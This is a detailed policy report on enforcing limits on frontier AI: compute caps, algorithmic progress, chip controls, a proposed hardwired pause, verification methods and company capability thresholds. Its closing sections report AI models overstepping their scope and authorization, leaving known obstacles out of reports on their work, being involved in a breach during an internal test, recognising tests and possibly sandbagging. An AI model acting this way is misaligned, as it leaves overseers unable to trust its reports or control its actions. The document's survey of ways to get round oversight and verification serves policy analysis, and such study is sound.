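With no restrictions on research, then, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might keep developers below the level of 2025's largest models for more than a decade or for only 18 months. Aguirre acknowledges this problem, citing a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He says a limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend.

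The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, while MIRI's includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds a further 3× a year. Multiplying this by the pretraining estimate gives 9× a year, and at that rate a 500-fold gain would take 2.8 years.

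MIRI's figure also describes catch-up, meaning how fast developers can reproduce a level of ability someone has already reached. They can copy the leader's published methods and train on its models' answers. Under a cap, they would eventually run out of stronger models to copy. Benchmarks also exaggerate the rate if developers tune later models to the tests, or if the questions leak into the training data. For these reasons, 60× is an unreliable estimate of progress under a cap, though it may be reasonable for the first year or two.

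The data are also thin. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 3× figure, warns in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that existing estimates depend on limited observations and dubious statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. He suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models with similar training budgets and estimated gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale.

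### Whether a cap would slow progress itself

All of these calculations assume that progress would continue at the same rate under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They tried to find out which inventions were responsible for an estimated 22,000-fold increase in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made a difference of less than 2×, and together they accounted for less than 10×.

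Most of the remaining gain seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the advantage was about 77 times at the scale of training runs in 2017. By their reconstruction, the move to Transformers and a better balance between N and D together produced 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

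Compute budgets for notable models grew by about 4.1× a year over the same period. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from a few inventions that helped more as developers applied them at larger scales. A cap would stop those benefits from growing. But the evidence is indirect, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the model in the worked example. A cap would also not remove the advantage that the Transformer already provides at 10²⁴ FLOP.

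A cap could also make new ideas harder to test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Smaller advances need much less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the draft agreement's proposed monitoring threshold.

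A cap would therefore probably slow the big advances more than the small ones. Gundlach's 1.6× is perhaps the closest estimate of the progress that would remain, since it holds model size and data fixed, but it may leave out the data improvements that Ho thinks matter most. Any figure is a guess, because nobody has observed frontier research under a cap.

### Ways to get more from a permitted model

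A cap on training doesn't limit how long a finished model can reason. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled in the Standard harness when ARC Prize let it reason for longer, with no additional training. Reasoning takes little compute compared with training. At about two FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 10¹¹ parameters can produce a million tokens of reasoning with 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one six-millionth of the compute used to train it in the worked example.

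Barnett replies that if reasoning becomes dangerous only with a great deal of compute, it will require large clusters, which the authorities will already be monitoring. This argument holds for thousands of copies of a model running for weeks, but not for a single long answer, which 16 chips could easily produce. Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second wouldn't catch that answer either, because the same model would have to produce 500 million tokens per second to reach it.

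The draft agreement partly addresses this problem by counting reinforcement learning, the main way developers teach models to reason well, as training. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP would therefore apply to any large effort to improve an existing model's reasoning. The agreement places no limit on better prompts, and a better harness would also fall outside a rule about changes to a model's parameters.

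Distillation is another way around a cap. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's skill without repeating the larger model's training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. A rule that counts only the small model's own training leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. A model with 10¹⁰ parameters could train on more than 160 billion tokens of such answers before reaching 10²² FLOP, so the draft agreement would not require anyone to approve the run.

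Distillation mostly teaches a small model what a larger one can already do, so it is better at spreading abilities than at creating new ones. This makes it a modest problem if the cap takes effect before any model is dangerous, but a serious one if the cap comes later. The cap in the draft applies to future training, so existing strong models would keep running and producing answers that other models could learn from. Regulators could restrict training on AI-generated text, but they would need a reliable way to detect it. Scher thinks that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before anyone can use them.

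Developers could also spread one training run over many small sites. Sixteen H100s need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP, but 24 such clusters could do it in a month if they lost no time communicating. The chips for all 24 would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices. In practice the clusters would lose time, because the chips in a training run have to exchange huge amounts of data and ordinary internet connections are slow. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish more efficient methods for training across sites. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise it. The draft agreement limits memory and treats chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to work together, but inspectors would still have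 to discover the connection.

### Lowering the cap

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve, which the draft agreement allows. Scher and colleagues based their thresholds on the algorithms of mid-2025. If efficiency has improved by 3× a year since August 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2026 can match a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. At 60× a year, it can match one of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that adopted the draft today would probably have to start with a lower cap.

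The cap would also have to keep falling. If it started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach 10²² in a little over four years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would get there in just over one. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate. Starting at 16 H100s, it would fall below a single chip in two and a half years at the slower rate. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

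A schedule of reductions also depends on progress being smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, about as much as two years of normal progress. A similar invention made in secret could make a cap obsolete before officials noticed. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different approaches to AI that may need far less compute. A limit on training compute would offer little protection against them.

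### Restricting the research

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". Barnett agrees that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. It is harder to check that rivals obey these than a limit on compute, because a better training method can be a few lines of code, while a data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

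Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help such a limit hold. He considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret programme, an established AI company, and a small group of researchers acting on their own. He puts most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for exposing secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards. Governments could also interview researchers, search their computers and run sting operations to catch people willing to join a covert project.

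The number of people to watch is small enough to make this plausible. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. He expects most of them to stop if the work becomes illegal, and guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends heavily on whether researchers believe governments would enforce the law.

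For known companies, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and alert inspectors only when it found signs of prohibited research, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Resident auditors could help, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

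One of his most useful ideas is to check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it fully. Most large clusters would be monitored, and inspectors would see that the code contained something new. To avoid this, the group would have to hide a large data centre as well as its research. The check therefore reduces what a violator can gain from a discovery, though it doesn't prevent the discovery itself.

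The plan would do much less to limit small experiments. If half of the important innovations need fewer than eight H100s, a research group can do valuable work on equipment that nobody has to declare. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a government could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate more.

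Prohibited research would also be hard to define. Scher leaves the definition open, and under the draft agreement officials would have to distinguish general advances from work on specific applications, but a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression, or suppress harmless science by applying the rules badly. In the United States, the restrictions might also face a constitutional challenge. American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is compatible with free speech. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question.

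Automating AI research would undermine the approach most. Interviews, whistleblowers and employment records work because research depends on people with scarce skills, who may reveal what they are doing. An AI system that can do the research needs only chips, and its owner can copy it at will. Governments would then have to control what such systems do on every suitable cluster, or adopt a cruder rule such as a cap on the share of compute that a company uses for research. Scher would prefer to stop anyone from building such systems. He suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring models to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Companies already sell models that are very good at programming, so these rules could restrain future models but would not affect existing copies.

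## Could chips and data centres be used to enforce a limit?

A cap on training compute works only if somebody can count the world's AI chips and find out what their owners do with them, so most proposals for enforcing a limit start with hardware. One proposal from October 2026 would go further and have factories stop making chips that can train new models.

### Few suppliers

AI chips are made by a long chain of companies, and several steps have only one or two suppliers. A few large American companies do most of the design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names the leader, Nvidia, along with AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with data-centre operators such as Google. Factories called fabs then print the circuits onto silicon. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need rare expertise to tune the process until enough chips work.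 The campaign group PauseAI estimates in *Building the Pause Button* that Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips.

The most advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and it gets their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. This equipment is hard to move discreetly. William Fithian, Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all at the University of California, Berkeley, write in Mint that the machines travel in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places.

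Governments could therefore watch a few suppliers instead of every data centre in the world. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. Some of the same factories also make phone chips, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI chips are different enough that inspectors could block them while letting phone chips through.

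China is trying to escape this dependence. Export controls prevent its leading chipmaker, SMIC, from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but SMIC has made fairly advanced chips with an older type of machine. Fithian says that China has come closer than any other country to having the whole supply chain within its borders, though it still needs foreign components. He thinks it would be very hard to complete the chain secretly if American and Chinese intelligence agencies were both looking for such an attempt. If a country outside the agreement tried openly, he claims only that others could slow it down a lot.

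### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Fithian, a statistician, and Holliday, a philosopher, explain the plan in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check on the other.

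Chip factories would first stop making chips that can train AI models, such as the Nvidia processors in the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Designers could also restrict these chips to models approved as meeting safety standards.

Inference-only chips would take time to arrive, so governments would also have to register the training-capable chips that companies already own and check that nobody was using them for training. Owners would retire these chips as the new ones became plentiful. After that, a country that wanted to break the agreement would first have to manufacture training-capable chips. Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years, and in the Mint article the length depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

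This plan differs from an ordinary pause because it retires the old chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause even if everyone complies, so a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. Under the hardwired pause, that growth would be in chips unsuited to training.

As an exception to the plan, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These sites would need especially close supervision because, late in the pause, they would hold most of the world's legal training hardware.

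### What training needs that inference does not

A neural network consists mostly of layers that multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W:

y = Wx

Inference repeats this from the first layer to the last and leaves W alone. Training does the same multiplication, measures the error at the end, and then works backwards through the layers. For each layer it calculates g, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each element of y. Two more multiplications follow:

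Wᵀg, which carries the error back to the previous layer

gxᵀ, which gives the effect of each weight on the error

The computer then adjusts the weights by a small step η:

W ← W − η(gxᵀ)

Each of the three multiplications costs about the same, so training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

Chips used for training also have to keep each layer's x until the backward pass reaches it, and constantly write new weights. With a common training method, the weights and the records needed to adjust them take about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with two for running the model. For a model with 10¹¹ parameters, that is 1.6 terabytes instead of 200 gigabytes. The chips must also communicate quickly. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every processor in a training run has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. For inference,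 only the chips that hold one copy of the model need to work together.

The most thorough way to exclude training is to build the weights into the chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes designs that put them in read-only memory or in the layout of the metal wiring. The weights on such a chip can't be changed, and a circuit built to calculate Wx doesn't automatically calculate Wᵀg, which backpropagation needs. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that chips made for one model already exist but are a poor investment while new models keep replacing old ones. A pause would remove that drawback. Hardwiring would also make mistakes harder to fix, since a flaw would remain in every copy of the model until somebody replaced the chip or switched it off.

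A less drastic option is a programmable chip that is bad at training. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a graphics processor uses only a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, which depends mainly on memory. A chip for this work could therefore have much less arithmetic capacity without becoming much slower for users. If designers cut that capacity to a tenth, a violator would need about a million chips to match the 100,000 behind Astra. But they couldn't cut it indefinitely, because reading a long prompt takes far more arithmetic than writing the answer.

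Today's inference chips don't meet this standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists products from Groq and Amazon among its examples, but warns that people could probably use some of them for training with little effort. It rates chips designed to be inefficient at training as moderately feasible, within one to four years.

Google's experience suggests that there is a market for inference chips, but that the restriction could be short-lived. Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for inference, in May 2016. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that it had 30 times the performance per watt of the graphics processors of the time. Just a year later, Google revealed a version for training, which it had started work on before the first announcement. A company that can make one kind of chip can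 probably soon make the other, so inspectors would have to stay in the fabs for the whole pause.

### Controls on ordinary chips

Governments could also control chips without redesigning them so completely. The simplest control is a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and colleagues' proposal to monitor every cluster above 16 H100s would need something like this. Fithian thinks a registry is realistic because the chips are expensive capital goods, and companies create records when they make them, sell them and write them off against tax. A business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

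A registry becomes out of date when somebody moves a chip. Location checks can help detect this. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light. The check can confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but if the chip fails, officials still have to find it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that honest owners would benefit too, because they could easily show that they had not passed their chips to a banned buyer.

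Expiring licences would let a regulator disable a chip. In the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a circuit in the chip generates a random 128-bit number. The regulator signs the number with a private key, and this signature serves as the licence. The circuit checks it against a public key wired permanently into it. Each new number needs a new licence, so the chip's owner can't reuse an old one. With a million chips, a thousand of these circuits in each and two licences per circuit per day for five years, the chance that a new number matches an old licence is at most about 10⁻²⁵. If the regulator stopped signing, the chips would shut down within about a day.

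Shutting down a chip also stops whatever harmless work it is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes existing proposals for being all or nothing, and recommends chips that officials could slow by degrees, using controls that the AI model could not reach.

Limits on the links between chips would make large training runs harder but leave small clusters usable. Nvidia has already sold a chip with a fixed limit of this kind, the H800, which is a version of the H100 with slower links. It designed the chip for China to comply with American export rules, and tighter rules stopped those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Working around the slower links took developers time and effort, but the links didn't prevent a training run several times larger than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

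With attested training, the chip would produce a signed record of the code and data used in a training run. Nvidia's H100 already has part of what this requires, a sealed area that can prove which software it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists certificates for whole workloads among the proposed mechanisms, but these would depend on a more secure kind of chip that has only been proposed.

| Control | What it would allow | State of development |
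|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Officials decide who may buy chips | In force in the United States since October 2022 |
| Worldwide registry | Inspectors know who owns each chip | Proposed, though sales and tax records exist |
| Location check | Owners prove roughly where a chip is | Could be ready in about a year |
| Expiring licence | Regulators disable chips remotely | Published circuit design |
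| Limit on links | Regulators keep clusters small | Fixed limits exist, adjustable ones are proposals |
| Attested training | Developers prove what they trained | Sealed areas exist, full training records are a proposal |
| Inference-only chip | Companies run models but can't practically train them | Specialised chips exist, training-resistant ones may take one to four years |

The estimate for location checks comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026). Avellar looked for methods that the United States could introduce in about a year. The paper also covers checks on who is buying or renting chips and what they do with them. The American agency responsible for export controls has too few staff to do all this, so Avellar would give much of the work to exporters and independent auditors.

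### Finding chips and checking what they do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets out three goals for inspectors: locate the computing power, confirm that the chips they know about aren't doing a large training run, and make sure that safety test results are authentic.

Registries, location checks and ordinary intelligence work serve the first goal. The other two goals lose much of their value without a fairly complete count of chips, because a violator would train on undeclared chips.

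For the second goal, inspectors can start with the pattern of chip activity, because chips calculate and communicate differently during training and inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that software can currently tell the two apart, but may no longer be able to as they become more alike.

Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. For example, a data-centre operator could keep a log of the questions its models received and the answers they gave. Inspectors would pick some at random, run them again on a trusted computer and compare the results. If a fraction f of the log is false, the chance of catching at least one false entry in n checks is

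1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the log is false, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing it. The inspectors would also compare the logged work with what the chips could have done in that time, because a large gap would leave room for secret training. The same method can verify a permitted training run if the developer saves the data, the random numbers and regular copies of the weights. *Beyond Training* lists such proofs of training among the proposed mechanisms.

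The third goal matters because a company could show inspectors a weak model and sell a strong one. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, and altering even one weight would change the fingerprint. Proving that the model in use has the same fingerprint is harder. A sealed area of the chip could certify this, or the developer could supply a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from the tested model. *Beyond Training* lists both approaches, and neither is routine for frontier models.

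Inspectors could do much of this in person while the technology matures. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies. They could question employees and read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The companies already run the monitoring systems this would need.

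### Smuggling and the existing stock

Existing export controls have not kept track of chips after their sale. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the buyers. In this case and a similar one from 2025, investigators reconstructed the route months or years later from shipping and payment records.

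Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy 32,000 chips. If they all ended up in one cluster and ran at full speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in about six months. At realistic speeds it would take more than a year. Smugglers probably spread the chips among many buyers, but the number is still significant.

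Fithian's main reply is that the scale of training would make evasion difficult. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, at a site larger than Central Park. An evader would have to gather a similar number of chips and convince everyone for months that they were being used for something else, such as profitable inference. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Smuggling also only moves existing chips, so the number of training-capable chips would stop growing once fabs stopped making them.

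This argument is convincing at the start of a pause but less so towards the end. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable new paper out*, suggest that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which authorities can no longer find a training run. Suppose that point is 16 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. An Astra-sized run would have to become 6,250 times as efficient to fit, ignoring differences between types of chip and allowing the same training time. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, this would take

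| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 18.6 |
| 3× | 8.0 |
| 16× | 3.2 |

If progress runs at 3× a year, the breakdown point would come before a ten-year pause ended. But a pause, like a cap on training, would probably slow progress, which makes the slower rates more plausible. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. They also say that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips.

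### Reinforcement learning on permitted chips

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, but chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text. If they use 5% of it while generating and 40% while learning, generation takes about 73% of the chip time, even when the model learns from every token. A violator could try to generate the attempts openly on inference-only chips and hide a much smaller cluster for the learning.

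Restricting inference-only chips to approved models would largely block this. The hidden cluster's first update would change the model's weights, and the permitted chips could not run the changed model. Holliday says the chips would prevent further training whether a person or an existing model attempted it. The violator could still secretly distil an approved model into another one, so inspectors would also have to look for the hidden cluster.

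Ordinary graphics processors have no such restriction, and they would do most of the world's inference in the early years of a pause. A reader commenting on Koopmanschap and Barten's announcement points out that allowing inference makes monitoring harder, because there is always legitimate activity to hide behind. A ban on running large clusters at all would be much easier to check, but it would take away AI products people already use.

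A pause on training also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if somebody has already trained a dangerous system, governments would have to focus on controlling inference, and controls on training would matter less. Inference-only chips could help in that case only if the approval process excluded the dangerous system.

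### Tampering

A chip's owner can keep it in a private laboratory for years, which leaves plenty of time to attack it. Software changes alone can also put a chip to uses its manufacturer didn't intend. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes training with the AI processors in phones, which manufacturers include mainly for inference. The method left the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. The phone's main processor stored and updated the additional weights, while the AI processor did the heavy multiplications, including those for the backward pass. Training had to pause whenever the phone overheated, so this is nowhere near frontier training.

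Physical tampering is harder to do on a large scale. A laboratory that needed one day to alter each chip would take 274 years to alter 100,000. Partly to slow tampering, the off-switch design puts many separate circuits in each chip, so an attacker who disabled one would still have to disable the others. Stealing the regulator's private key would be much more efficient, because the thief could issue valid licences for every chip with the matching public key. Nobody could change a public key that the manufacturer had wired in. Read-only weights avoid this weakness because they don't depend on a secret.

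### Secrecy and lead times

Inspection exposes trade secrets. AI Frontiers concedes that its plan would let auditors from competing nations read AI companies' code and internal messages. But inspectors could enforce much more detailed rules than chips can, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without people.

The hardwired pause should eventually require less disclosure. An inspector who knows that all the chips in a building are inference-only has little need to read the code running on them. Governments would still have to reveal how many chips they own and let foreigners into their fabs, which may be hard to accept where the armed forces use the same suppliers.

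Time is a more serious problem. If training-resistant chips take one to four years to develop, governments can either halt production of ordinary AI chips now and accept a shortage, or wait and let the stock of training-capable chips grow. Developers move much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Until the new chips are ready, a pause that began now would depend on registries, inspections and workload checks. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

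## Can a limit be set on what models can do?

Limits on compute and chips restrict what developers can use to build a model, while a capability threshold limits what the model can do. The developer tests the model, and if it does too well at something dangerous, the developer must add safeguards or stop. Leading AI companies already set such thresholds for themselves. In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry, though they differ on how to measure ability and who should set the thresholds.

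### How a threshold works

The developer first has to define a danger precisely enough to test for it. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. The three fields that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

That list leaves out several abilities that matter for loss of control, including working independently for long periods, replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI put these in a separate group that it was still learning to measure. A model can get much better at all of them without crossing a threshold.

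Testers then need safe tasks to stand in for dangerous ones, since they can't ask a model to attack a real power grid. For cybersecurity, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. These tasks are easy to score but simpler than most real attacks.

The next step is to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers used it badly. If the model refuses to attempt a task, for example, the test measures its willingness and not its ability. The harness matters too, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. So does the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with a probability of

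1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

An attacker who can retry cheaply cares about the 88%. Testers who report only the 10% will underestimate the danger.

Staff then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, has separate sets of biological tests for the two levels. But the levels are defined in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores meet them. On a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and OpenAI rated it High. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, and OpenAI rated both Critical, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Nobody could rate a model that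 scored 37% from the definitions alone.

Finally, the company acts on the rating. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical needs them during development as well. Development has to stop only if OpenAI decides that its own safeguards are not good enough.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and released it the same month, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. This was consistent with the framework, because OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hacking, but also reports tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions, deceived users or tried to evade monitoring. It includes outside evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

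Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are faults of behaviour. Behaviour can vary independently of capability, and the framework's High and Critical levels measure only capability. So of the two decisions, the one that kept a model off the market was not based on a capability threshold.

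The interruption was short. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, and it resumed in October after cutting the models off from the internet. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement.

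It is unclear how far OpenAI fixed the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This seems similar to one of the complaints about GPT-6.1. However, OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so they may still be better than the shelved version.

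By the end of November, OpenAI had released four models at its highest cyber level, including GPT-6 Cyber, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes as limited to vetted customers. Reaching that level has changed the conditions of each release but has not yet prevented one. OpenAI can fairly reply that its framework never promised a halt, and that a dangerous ability behind good safeguards may do little harm. The weakness is that the company that profits from the release also decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

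Frameworks like this one also tend to apply late. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September that these frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a rule about release couldn't have stopped it. Altman said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

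Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted better alignment and security first, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This is probably the closest any company has come to waiting to build a model until a safety condition is met. But Anthropic set the condition itself and can drop it at any time.

### Why tests become less informative

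A test becomes less useful once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 76% in November, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. At that rate, scores would have reached 100% about six weeks later. A test with scores near 100% can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not how far past it the model is or which of two models is more dangerous. Testers then have to write harder tasks and decide where the old threshold falls on the new test.

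Even a good test is better at proving danger than safety. A model that writes a working attack plainly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or harness. A threshold based on tests will therefore tend to miss some models it should catch.

Tests of behaviour face a similar problem with rare failures. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

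3 / n

To show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers would need about 30,000 clean results in a row. Popular models handle far more tasks than that, so a model that passed could still fail many times. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

That assumption is getting weaker, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently afterwards. Running more tests doesn't rule this out, since the model may recognise all of them.

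Evaluation awareness could also distort tests of ability if a model held back when a high score would lead to restrictions. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about GPT-6.2, whose scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level. He has no evidence that the model was sandbagging, and small declines between versions are common. But the score alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has got worse or is holding back.

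OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by making its tests more realistic. It modelled one on the Hugging Face incident and put forbidden targets within the model's reach. GPT-6 Cyber went outside its task in fewer than 1% of runs, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is a real improvement if the models believed the test was ordinary work, but The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries about models spotting tests and changing their behaviour.

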